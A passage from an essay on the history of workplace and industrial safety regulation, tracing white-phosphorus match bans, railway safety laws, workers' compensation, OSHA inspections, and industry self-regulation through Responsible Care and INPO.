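The Salvation Army printed its reasons on the boxes and advertised heavily in its newspapers. In 1893 it announced a British Match Consumers' League. Members promised to buy only matches made in Britain without sweated labour or danger to workers, and to "worry" their grocer at least twice a week until he stocked the Army's brand. But sales were already falling, and the factory closed temporarily in 1894. According to Oxley-Brennan's *The Salvation Army match factory*, by 1899 it employed only 65 people in a building with room for 300. It closed for good in 1901.

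Even some Salvation Army members bought the cheaper matches. Janssen suggests that the Army had not considered how poor many of its members were. The experiment doesn't show what people would have paid for safety alone, because the price also covered higher wages and the matches lit only on the box. The American matches had neither drawback and still failed, though their maker had not told customers about the disease. The Army later claimed success, saying that commercial firms had followed its example, but Janssen finds no direct evidence that the factory hastened legislation.

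### Bryant and May in court

In the 1890s many writers described Bryant and May as a model company. It provided a doctor and a dentist, and workers could join a union. In January 1892 the *Star* newspaper found a woman who had lost half her jaw. The firm had paid her £1 a week for 31 weeks while she was ill. Bryant and May accused the paper of lying, but the Home Office confirmed 11 cases. The firm had sent sick workers home as soon as they showed symptoms, so inspectors did not see them. The government then issued special rules for match factories on ventilation, washing and medical examinations, and made firms report every case. The National Archives' *The 1888 matchgirls' strike* shows from Home Office files that many factories objected to the cost.

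In 1898 an inquest found that phosphorus had killed a Bryant and May worker named Cornelius Lean, and inquiries uncovered 17 cases that the firm had not reported. Over twenty years 47 of its workers had developed the disease and nine had died. The Home Office could prosecute only one of these cases, because the others fell outside a six-month time limit. Bryant and May pleaded guilty and received the maximum fines. With costs, these came to £25 9s, less than the firm had paid the woman in 1892 to stay at home. A month later inspectors prosecuted another firm, Moreland & Sons, for the same offence.

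Of the three experts who then advised the government, Thomas Oliver, a doctor, thought only a ban would make the work safe, while George Cunningham, a dentist, believed strict precautions would be enough. The government followed Cunningham's advice and tightened the rules. Firms had reported 21 cases in 1898, but reported only 12 in the eight years from 1900 to 1907.

The rules may not explain the whole fall in cases, because Bryant and May announced in 1901 that it would stop using white phosphorus. *Bryant, May and the Match Girls Part 3* (2014) attributes 15 of the 21 cases in 1898 to a single factory, so a change at one large firm could greatly reduce the national total. Bryant and May acted seven years before Parliament passed a ban, but it had argued against a ban and switched only after years of scandal, when a convenient substitute was available. At least four more people in England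 developed the disease between August 1908 and the summer of 1909, which suggests that some factories had not stopped using white phosphorus.

### From Finland to the Bern treaty

Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, when safety matches were the main alternative. Denmark had tried regulation first, but investigators found a disproportionate number of cases in a factory that obeyed every rule. By 1909 the Danes were so used to safety matches that they wanted no other kind, so the British preference for lucifers might also have faded. Switzerland's ban took effect in 1881, but people complained about the quality of the new matches, and the government repealed the ban a year later. It did not ban white phosphorus again until 1898.

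Countries that exported matches also worried about foreign competitors. Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they wanted a ban as soon as other countries adopted one. Sweden banned poisonous matches at home but let its factories make them for export. British officials feared that a ban would destroy jobs and export markets, and bring in foreign matches.

A treaty could reduce this fear by binding competitors to the same rule. At Bern in 1906, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland agreed to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. At least four of the seven had already banned them and Luxembourg had no match industry, so the treaty mostly confirmed existing bans. The British delegate abstained on his government's instructions, according to The Matchgirls Memorial's *Phossy Jaw*. Britain passed its own ban in December 1908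 and then joined. Ward's *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (1926) lists 16 countries and territories that had joined the original seven by 1925, including Belgium and Japan.

### The American campaign

The United States had 16 match factories in 11 states. In *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, Moss (1994) finds that nearly everyone involved supported abolishing white phosphorus matches, but no state wanted to act first for fear of driving the industry elsewhere. State legislatures were in the same position as the firms in the two-firm game, and the same fear has resurfaced in the dispute over state AI laws. Congress could not ban the matches outright because it had no power to regulate business within a state.

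Fear of acting first did not block every labour law. Moss notes that forty states introduced workers' compensation between 1911 and 1920. Injured workers in every state could already sue their employers, so compensation partly replaced an existing cost, while a ban on white phosphorus matches would have added a new one.

The American Association for Labor Legislation, led by reform-minded economists, took up the cause in 1909. It first had to show that there was a problem. Alice Hamilton, a doctor who studied industrial disease, had heard from other doctors that American factories were too clean for phossy jaw to occur, as she recalls in Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017).

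Government agents visited 15 factories, where they spoke mostly to managers and to employees at work, and found 16 cases. Andrews, the association's secretary, then visited the homes of workers from just three factories and found 82. People who fell ill often left without telling even close friends why, and those still employed were afraid they would lose their jobs if they talked. At one modern factory he found records of 40 cases, including 15 in which the victim lost one or both jaws.

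Congress did have the power to tax. Russia had taxed white phosphorus matches since 1892, and by 1906 they made up only one in 50 Russian matches. The association drafted a similar bill, which Congressman John Esch introduced, and Congress passed a version of it in 1912. From July 1913 manufacturers had to pay a tax of two cents per hundred white phosphorus matches, which added 10 to 20 cents to a box that sold for five cents. The Act also banned imports from 1913 and exports from 1914.

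### Why Diamond gave up its patent

The Diamond Match Company, the leading American manufacturer, owned the US patent on sesquisulphide matches. By January 1910 it had offered in writing to let other firms use the process on equal terms, but only if the law prohibited white phosphorus. Its competitors later signed licences. When a congressional committee asked whether they had signed because it was good business or because they felt compelled, their representative answered, "Through fear of impending legislation." Diamond then transferred the patent to trustees, who asked President Taft to call on the company to abandon it. He did, and Diamond gave up the patent on 28 January 1911, which left everyone free to use the process.

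Ward calls Diamond generous, and the company had spent heavily on ventilation and other precautions. But it had not stopped using white phosphorus while its rivals still used it. Henry Farnam, one of the association's leaders, recalled that Diamond began to cooperate only after investigators documented cases among its workers that it had denied. Its dentist had apparently overlooked them to keep his job.

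Commercial interest can explain the conditional offer. A ban would stop rivals from undercutting Diamond and, as long as Diamond held the patent, would also make them need a licence from it. But commercial interest alone would have favoured keeping the patent. Political pressure is the most likely reason Diamond gave it up, since Congress would have found it hard to defend a law that gave one company control of an industry, and a public request from the President was awkward to refuse. Diamond still got a rule that bound its competitors. Moss concludes that business leaders played an important part in the reform but depended on the academics and middle-class reformers who had started it.

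### After the bans

Phossy jaw disappeared from American match-making after the 1912 Act, according to *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996). Inspectors soon had a quick test that distinguished white phosphorus from the safe kinds. But the Act's tax applied only to matches. In 1925 federal investigators found cases of the disease at all three American fireworks plants that used white phosphorus and at a plant that prepared the chemical.

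### The four questions

1. *Was safety improving before the law?* It was in Britain, where reported cases fell sharply in the decade before the ban, though firms were already under special rules and had hidden many earlier cases. American factories had better ventilation and machinery than in the past, but nobody had counted cases over time.

2. *Did voluntary measures reach the laggards?* No. Bryant and May's switch did not end the disease in Britain, and the two firms that offered safer matches earlier, one on each side of the Atlantic, could not sell enough of them.

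3. *What did the law add?* Bans eliminated a disease that precautions had only reduced. Denmark had no known case in the 35 years after its ban. In Britain the ban itself probably prevented only a few cases a year, because the special rules and Bryant and May's switch had already done most of the work. The American Act probably prevented more, since Andrews knew of at least eight serious cases at just two factories in 1909. A ban was also easier to enforce, because an inspector could test a match but could not watch every worker wash her hands.

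4. *What other pressures were at work?* Newspapers exposed cases that firms had hidden, and compensation costs pushed the French state to find a substitute. That substitute made later bans much easier to keep than the Swiss ban of 1881. Foreign competition worked the other way and delayed action even where manufacturers were willing to change.

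## Railways, steel and the price of an injury in the United States

The tax of 1912 ended the use of white phosphorus in American matches by making it too expensive. In the same decade, most states required employers to pay a fixed amount for any workplace injury, whether or not they were to blame. Accident rates then fell for a generation, and some writers conclude that putting a price on harm improves safety more than detailed rules do. But railways had begun to fit safer equipment in the late 1880s, and the largest steel company started a safety programme before the states acted.

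### High output and high risk

Land, coal and timber were cheap in nineteenth-century America and labour was expensive, so companies chose methods that maximized output per worker. According to the economist Mark Aldrich, many of these methods were very dangerous. British coal was deep and expensive, so British miners extracted nearly all of it, supported the roof with waste rock and did little blasting. American miners worked in separate rooms, where they were hard to supervise, and blasted far more. They produced more coal per head than Europeans but died at a higher rate. From 1900 to 1904, 3.53 of every 1,000 American soft-coal miners died at work each year, compared with 1.28 of every 1,000 British miners. Ten years earlier the rates had been 2.52 and 1.61.

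High American wages were one reason employers chose labour-saving methods that were less safe, which doesn't fit the idea that safety simply rises with wealth.

The law also made accidents cheap. An injured worker could sue, but had to prove that the employer had been careless. Even then the employer could escape with any of three defences, which Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, illustrate with examples like these:

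- *Assumption of risk.* A steeplejack who fell off a steeple had known the danger when he took the job.
- *The fellow-servant rule.* A miner hurt in a roof fall could not collect if another miner had propped the roof badly.
- *Contributory negligence.* A motorman who drove too fast round a bend and hit a wall had failed to take care himself.

Some legal scholars have defended these rules as efficient. They argue that workers who knew a job was dangerous could demand extra pay and buy insurance with it, and that the fellow-servant rule gave them a reason to report careless colleagues. In practice, a lawsuit could take four years, and the witnesses usually worked for the employer and feared for their jobs. Most families settled out of court. In studies from the early 1900s, about 44% of the families of men who died at work received nothing, and the average payment, including those families,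 was a little over half a year's pay.

Those men's lost future earnings were worth ten to twenty times their annual pay. Employers therefore bore only about 3 to 6% of the lost earnings, unless they were already paying extra wages for the risk. The hypothetical sawmill that fitted three guards when it bore the full cost of its accidents would fit none if it bore 5% of it.

### Couplers and air brakes

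Brakemen on American freight trains rode on top of the cars to work the brakes by hand, and stepped between moving cars to couple them. Two inventions removed much of this work. Ely Janney's automatic coupler joined cars without anyone standing between them. George Westinghouse's air brake held the brakes off with compressed air, so they came on automatically when the pressure dropped, as Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* explains. Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, but did not have a version that worked on long freight trains until about 1887.

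Freight cars also travelled over many companies' lines, so a railway that bought the new equipment would still have to run trains full of other companies' old cars. The historian Steven Usselman argues that most railways fitted air brakes to freight trains only after they had found new ways to coordinate. This problem was easier to solve than the one in the two-firm game, because the new equipment also made trains more productive. Once most cars had it, a railway had little to gain by going without it.

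Railways began to install the equipment after 1888, five years before any federal law required it. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75 to 80% of its freight cars, according to notes on railway history published by Stanford University. But the Northern Pacific was well ahead of the industry. In 1889 fewer than 12% of American cars and locomotives had train brakes, and the figure took 21 years to pass 98%, according to an old textbook excerpted in Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*.

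Reformers had campaigned against coupling injuries since the 1870s. ASME credits Lorenzo Coffin, whom many dismissed as a crank, with winning an Iowa law in 1890 and a federal one in 1893. The first national accident statistics, published in 1889–90, helped his case by showing how many trainmen died. The federal law, usually called the Safety Appliance Act (U.S. Congress, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*), required automatic couplers and power brakes on interstate trains from January 1898. It also let railways that had fitted the equipment refuse other companies' cars that lacked it, which put commercial pressure on slower companies.

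Aldrich's figures show annual deaths per 1,000 trainmen, the workers who ran and assembled trains.

| | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, United States | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Coupling, Britain | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Falls from cars and overhead obstructions, United States | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| All causes, United States | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| All causes, Britain | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

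The American death rate from coupling fell by 55% in twelve years, nearly to the British rate. It fell by about 6% a year up to 1895 and 7% a year afterwards. If the earlier pace had continued, the 1901 rate would have been 0.83 instead of 0.78, so the 1898 deadline seems to have added little. But the 1895 figure comes two years after Congress passed the Act, and railways buying cars in those years knew what the law would soon require. Without the deadline, the decline might also have slowed once only the most reluctant companies were left, and three dates are too few to tell.

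Railway work remained dangerous even with the new equipment. The American death rate from causes other than coupling, falls and overhead obstructions rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 per 1,000. American trainmen were twice as likely to die at work as British ones in 1889, and more than three times as likely in 1901. Congress passed many more rules on railway equipment after 1900, but Aldrich thinks they achieved little in total because they dealt with minor risks.

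### US Steel and "Safety First"

In the year from July 1906, 526 people died in work accidents in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Of these, 195 died in steel mills, 42 of them in accidents with cranes. The reformer Crystal Eastman investigated every death and published her findings in 1910. Managers usually blamed accidents on careless workers, but she concluded that the employer's desire to prevent them mattered most. *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, Jason Crawford's history of factory safety for The Roots of Progress, retells her investigation.

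By then U.S. Steel, the largest company in the industry, had voluntarily started to hire safety engineers, teach workers about hazards and compensate the injured. *Liberalism at Work*, a critical history of federal safety regulation, says that journalists had publicised deaths in the mills and that the company feared accidents would encourage its workers to unionise. The company was also under pressure from state legislatures, which were starting to limit employers' legal defences, and from juries, which were awarding larger sums.

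By U.S. Steel's own account, its accidents fell by 43% within a few years, sparing an estimated 2,000 men a year from death or injury. According to the Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas*, Inland Steel cut its accident rate by 55% and Jones and Laughlin by 71%. The "Safety First" movement spread from steel to other industries, and companies set up the National Safety Council to share what they learned.

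Most smaller companies did not follow. The Department of Labor says that U.S. Steel and other large firms realised this and supported compulsory compensation for every employer. Like the Staffordshire potters, these firms wanted the law to make their competitors do what they themselves were already doing.

### A price for every injury

Congress raised the price of railway accidents first. A 1908 law sharply limited the defences interstate railways could use when injured workers sued, and Aldrich estimates that a worker's death, which had cost a railway perhaps $200, now cost it $2,000. The law also gave railways a reason to obey safety rules. If a railway's breach of a safety statute contributed to an injury, the railway could not argue that the worker had accepted the risk, according to a Supreme Court case on Justia.

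For other industries, the states raised the price through workers' compensation. In *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000), Fishback and Kantor show how it worked, using New Jersey's law of 1911:

1. A man with a wife and two children, who earns the national average of $14.83 a week, dies in an accident at work. His widow does not have to prove that the employer was careless.
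2. The law sets her payment at 45% of his wage, or $6.67 a week, for up to 300 weeks, plus $100 for the funeral.
3. The employer or its insurer pays her each week. At 5% interest the payments are worth $1,840 on the day they begin, or about two and a half years of his pay.
4. In return, the family gives up the right to sue.

Workers who survived an accident received part of their wages after a waiting period of three days to two weeks. Fishback and Kantor calculate that an insurer in New Jersey would expect to pay out $8.81 a year for each worker, or about 1.2% of wages. Across several states, compensation paid workers 1.7 to 4 times as much as the old system had.

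Some workers paid for these benefits themselves through lower wages. Coal miners' hourly wages fell by about 1.7 cents for every cent of expected benefit, which was enough to cover their employers' insurance costs too. That fits the theory of the wage premium for risk, since employers can offer a smaller premium if workers will be compensated for injuries. Wages in the unionised building trades hardly changed.

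Employers still had a strong reason to prevent accidents. Crawford describes how companies set up safety departments, whose engineers covered gears and belts and fitted locks that stopped a machine from starting without its guard. They redesigned levers so that bumping into one would turn the machine off instead of on. Ford's engineers improved their tools and gave the drawings to the toolmakers. In time manufacturers fitted guards as standard, so even a small workshop that never thought about safety got them when it replaced a machine.

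In steel, injuries per million hours worked fell from 44.1 in 1910–13 to 11.7 in 1937–39, and deaths fell from 0.40 to 0.13. Small firms improved less, partly because insurers charged them much the same premium however many accidents they had. At New Jersey's rates, a company with 10,000 workers that paid its own claims would expect to spend about $88,000 a year on them, so halving its accidents would save it $44,000. A workshop with 20 workers on a flat premium would pay an insurer about $290 a year even if it halved its accidents.

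Some insurers offered discounts to safer firms, but according to the Department of Labor, the discounts were too small to make much difference. In the department's view, insurers did more good by sending inspectors, as the boiler insurers had.

### Was it the price?

Crawford argues that a simple change in the law making employers pay for injuries did more for safety than detailed rules could have. States had fewer than one inspector per thousand workplaces, and juries of fellow businessmen often acquitted manufacturers. Legislators struggled to write rules specific enough to enforce but suited to every kind of factory, and new technology soon made the rules obsolete. A price on injuries let each company look for the cheapest way to prevent them. Crawford says he doesn't know whether Europe, which relied more on rules about guarding machines, did better or worse.

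Studies of deaths give mixed support for this view. In 1976 James Chelius compared deaths from machinery in 26 states between 1900 and 1940. He found that stricter liability and workers' compensation both reduced these deaths, after allowing for each state's safety regulations. But he had to measure deaths per member of the whole labour force, even though working hours and the use of machinery varied greatly between states. When David Buffum reanalysed the data in 1992 with more control variables, some versions of his analysis showed a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Buffum did find that the federal liability law reduced railway accidents.

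In coal mining, by contrast, Fishback found that death rates were 20% higher under stricter liability laws and 28% higher under workers' compensation. The study covered 23 states from 1903 to 1930 and had better data on hours worked. Buffum found similar increases in a separate sample. Fishback and Kantor suggest that miners took more risks because they knew they would be compensated if hurt. Mine owners paid them by the ton, so a miner who loaded one more car before propping the roof earned more. A factory foreman could check on 60 men in about two hours, but in a mine this took all day, and owners found it cheaper to pay for the extra accidents than to hire enough supervisors.

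That explanation may be only partly right. Boal (2018), in *Work intensity and worker safety in early twentieth-century coal mining*, estimates from about 500 mines that working 10% faster raised deaths by about 5%. On that estimate, miners would have had to work more than 60% faster to raise deaths by 28%. They may have skipped precautions in other ways, and mines may have reported deaths more fully once families could claim for them. Veljanovski (2021), in *The Impact of Employers' Liability on 19th‐Century U.K. Coalmining Fatalities*, finds little evidence that Britain's liability reforms of 1880 and 1897 changed the death rate. So the evidence that making employers pay for injuries saved lives comes from railways and, less certainly, factories, where employers could reduce accidents by changing the equipment.

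Other changes were also making factories safer. Electric motors replaced the belts and shafts that had caught workers' hair and clothes, and electric light made hazards easier to see. Workers also changed jobs less often, so there were fewer beginners, who had more accidents. One steel company found that people in their first 30 days had accidents at 12 times the company's average rate. If such beginners made up 5% of a mill's workers, they would have 60% of its accidents, and halving their number alone would cut the accident rate by nearly 30%.

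Crawford reports Aldrich's estimate that, after allowing for turnover and working hours, better safety technology and practices reduced injuries by 3.7% a year from 1926 to 1945, or by about half over the whole period. The estimate is good evidence that safety engineering worked, but it does not show how much of that engineering was due to compensation laws.

The timing suggests that a large part of the decline in steel injuries was not due to compensation laws. Crawford gives an injury rate of 80.8 per million hours for 1907 and 9.7 for 1939. If these figures are comparable with the rate of 44.1 for 1910–13, about half of the decline came before Pennsylvania's compensation law took effect in 1916. Companies in those years were responding to bad publicity, the threat of unions and the prospect of new laws.

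Comparing compensation with rules that states barely enforced shows that a price on harm works better than a neglected rule, but not that it works better than a rule that inspectors enforce. Some states adopted compensation and enforceable rules at the same time. In 1911 Wisconsin introduced workers' compensation and created a commission that could write and enforce safety rules without new legislation. By 1936 this had become the usual way for states to regulate workplace safety.

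Fishback finds that large coal companies limited the scope of state safety laws and pressed for rules that states enforced more against miners than against managers. He adds that the pattern varied by industry.

### Federal inspectors

For most of the twentieth century, private bodies wrote the safety standards that American companies used, and compliance was usually voluntary. *Liberalism at Work* reports that in the late 1960s the main standards body allowed 160 trade associations but only six trade unions to take part in its committees. In 1970 Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which gave OSHA power to set and enforce national standards. Even after the Act passed, almost no workplace with fewer than 500 employees had an organised programme to prevent accidents and illness.

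The trend before the Act explains about two thirds of the fall in workplace deaths by 1993, but the trend for injuries depends on the starting year. Aldrich gives a manufacturing injury rate of 24.2 per million hours in 1926, 12.0 in 1960 and 15.2 in 1970. The rate therefore fell by about 1% a year between 1926 and 1970, but rose by 2.4% a year over the last ten of those years. If that rise would otherwise have continued, OSHA deserves credit for the flat injury rates after 1973 that Kniesner and Leeth counted against it. But accidents usually rise in a boom, when factories hire many new workers, so the increase would probably have stopped without OSHA.

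Studies of individual inspections avoid this problem. Some early ones, including one by Viscusi in 1979, found no effect but could not rule out selection bias. Levine and colleagues largely avoided that bias by studying California's random inspections, which cut injuries by about 9%. They used compensation claims to measure injuries because inspectors often make firms keep fuller records, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit. The benefit lasted at least five years. Inspected firms were no more likely to close and had no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

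A Labor Department review rates the evidence from the study by Levine and colleagues as moderate because the researchers had to choose the comparison group themselves. They did not know which other firms California had considered for inspection, so they chose firms of the same kind and region. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which makes a large bias unlikely. The firms averaged only 34 employees and were in hazardous industries, so many were the kind of small employer that voluntary programmes and flat premiums had failed to reach.

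Levine told Congress there was no comparable evidence for OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise workplaces with good safety systems. OSHA says members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a workplace must have a below-average injury rate to join and remain a member. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Some will have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those can join, so the members will appear to have improved.

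Publicity can extend the effect of an inspection to firms that inspectors never visit. From 2009 OSHA sent a press release to local media when it fined a workplace $40,000 or more. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared workplaces near those fined just above that threshold with workplaces near those fined just below it. The two groups should otherwise have been much alike. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where he teaches. Injuries also fell, and OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to reduce violations as much.

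Johnson thinks employers wanted to avoid trouble with their own workers. In a 2022 presentation he reported that publicity had larger effects where unions and local newspapers were strong, so it may become less effective as both decline. Publicity also depends on inspectors, who have to find violations before OSHA can publicise them.

The most recent evidence comes from *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff et al., February 2026), which examined 37 publications from Europe and North America and combined suitable results with those of an earlier review. Inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than uninspected ones, with a plausible range of 3% to 43%. Results for compensation claims were mixed, and none of the studies covered occupational diseases. Few of the studies had a design as strong as the California study's,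 so its 9% estimate is probably a better guide to the effect of a single inspection.

Schubert and colleagues also repeat an estimate by the American union federation AFL-CIO that the 1970 Act has saved more than 712,000 lives. They note that automation and the move to safer industries also played a part.

### The four questions

1. *Was safety improving before the law?* It was for railway coupling and in steel, where companies had begun to act several years before the main laws took effect. In coal mining it was getting worse. Before the 1970 Act, deaths had been falling for decades, but factory injuries had risen since 1960.

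2. *Did voluntary measures reach the laggards?* Company safety programmes rarely spread beyond large firms. Safer machines did reach small workshops eventually, because manufacturers stopped selling the old kind. On the railways, a company could not get the full benefit of the new equipment until its slowest partners had it too.

3. *What did the law add?* The Safety Appliance Act probably sped up a change that was already happening, but the figures are too sparse to say by how much. Making employers pay for injuries seems to have reduced deaths on the railways and perhaps in factories, but not in coal mines. Inspection has the clearest effect, with about 9% fewer injuries at the firms inspectors visit. OSHA's effect on the national death rate is less certain, and by 1993 it was probably no more than a third of the total fall.

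4. *What other pressures were at work?* Railways wanted the productivity that came with better brakes and couplers, and steel companies wanted to keep out unions. Electrification and lower staff turnover reduced accidents as well. Disasters mattered most in coal mining, where six explosions killed 276 men in 1940 and Congress introduced federal inspection the following year.

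## Two industries that police themselves: chemicals and nuclear power

OSHA and the compensation laws put pressure on firms from outside. American chemical companies and nuclear utilities also tried to supervise their own industries, in both cases after a disaster at one company had damaged the rest. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies later adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care.

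Outside checks have often followed disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that American drug companies did not need approval to sell a new medicine until after 1937, when one containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with a law, whereas chemical companies and nuclear utilities wrote rules for themselves. Both industries were already subject to federal law, so their record shows what self-regulation can add to binding regulation, but not how they would have behaved without it.

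### The Responsible Care code

Canadian chemical companies started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the industry had versions of it in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted it in October 1989.

By then the industry was unpopular. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful firm could do little on its own to repair its reputation. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, finds that such codes arose only in industries that the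 public and the government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution and the later use of products. They listed more than 100 practices for companies to follow but did not specify what results companies should achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox note that a company could have met this requirement with a programme to use less office paper.

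Each member assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outside check was required. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other, and the association preferred to help members that fell behind, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It also held thousands of meetings a year, where the better companies could put pressure on the worse ones. Neil Gunningham had already identified collective action problems in the programme in *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council.

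### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used federally required reports of toxic releases to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987, the first year of reporting, to 1996. They weighted chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and judged each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

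Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. Large firms, well-known firms and firms that made little besides chemicals were also more likely to belong, and all of these had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The dirtier firms may have joined to learn from the cleaner ones, or to use membership as what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", since a code makes firms look alike to outsiders and a careless firm can cite it after an accident.

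The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years. But members improved more slowly than other firms. After 1990, when the programme was under way, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about the same pace.

This does not prove that the programme made members perform worse. A firm may have joined because its emissions were hard to cut, or members may have reported their releases more fully and so looked dirtier at the start. King and Lenox therefore compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, and found that the effect of membership became too small to distinguish from chance. Few firms could be compared this way, because the number of members in the sample grew only from 130 to 160 after 1990.

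Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and handled selection differently. Their method relies on firms joining Responsible Care as a whole while each plant pollutes separately. For example, if local officials pressed the chemical company Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow would have to do some of the work that Responsible Care requires, so it would have more reason to join. Joining would make its Louisiana plant a member's plant too. The pressure in New Jersey should not by itself change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes, so if plants in that position become dirtier than similar plants elsewhere, membership is the likely cause.

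This doesn't work for firms with only one plant, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors of membership, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

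The size of this effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger with a smaller sample, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most tests and an increase of 7 to 9% in a few. The method could also mislead if a firm under pressure in New Jersey moved its dirtiest work to Louisiana, because the extra pollution would look like a result of membership. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a wider dispute in which some researchers find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others are equally convinced they are useless or harmful.

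*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. The two results are compatible, since an explosion can wreck the firm's own plant and bring the whole industry into the news, while a steady release of chemicals may cost the firm nothing. The code seems to have worked better where members already had their own reasons to be careful.

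If Responsible Care did not reduce emissions, they fell for other reasons. Lenox, who taught at Duke University, told its student newspaper that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production. Federal law also played a part, because the Clean Air Act required plants that released large amounts of hazardous air pollutants to install the kind of equipment that the cleanest plants in their category already used.

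### Outside auditors arrive

The industry replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party checks. Its representative noted that the World Summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. That recognition does not rebut the finding about emissions, but the reforms did address the lack of outside checks. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of the change, reports that every member needed certification by an independent auditor from 2005.

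In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. In the trade magazine Chemical Processing, Basta acknowledges that the industry may have started the programme to head off regulation after Bhopal, but he considers its later development remarkable because compliance and audits became compulsory.

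Both judge how the programme works more than what it achieved. The studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger stop in 2001, so they are not evidence against the audited version, and their warning is limited to programmes without independent certification. But an auditor's certification that a company has a sound management system does not show that the company pollutes less.

### How INPO inspects a plant

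Utilities join INPO voluntarily, but every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls INPO's process far more intrusive than anything his own agency does. INPO monitors operating data continuously and periodically sends teams to each plant. The NRC relies on INPO to oversee some of the industry's training.

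In 1988, the Philadelphia Electric Company sent the NRC confidential INPO records on its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania (Austin, 1988). The records show how an evaluation worked.

1. A team watched people at work and compared what it saw with written objectives, one of which was that managers should monitor daily activities.
2. It listed problems, recommended remedies and checked whether earlier evaluations had found the same faults.
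3. INPO presented the findings to the utility's chief executive at a closing meeting.
4. It placed the plant in a category, the lowest of which was 5. A plant with a poor rating received extra visits and had its next evaluation sooner.

INPO does not publish its ratings, but its president has presented them to the chief executives at their annual conference, so each can see how his plants compare with the others. King and Lenox observe that being exposed as a laggard is embarrassing even in private. The other executives also have reason to care about the country's worst plant, because an accident there could lead to their own being closed.

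Insurers add financial pressure. In 1984 Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited required Philadelphia Electric to share every INPO evaluation of its reactors as a condition of cover. According to Camacho, insurers still use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Liability puts less pressure on operators in this industry than in most. The economist Anthony Heyes argues that the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear accidents, has largely freed individual operators from paying for damage outside the plant.

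### Asleep at Peach Bottom

INPO's evaluators found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told Philadelphia Electric's top two executives that supervisors were unwilling to correct poor work. A year later, INPO put the plant in its lowest category. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Philadelphia Electric's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He wrote again because the executives had been so defensive, and in April 1986 he met them privately after an incident with the reactor's control rods. INPO raised the plant's rating to 4 that autumn.

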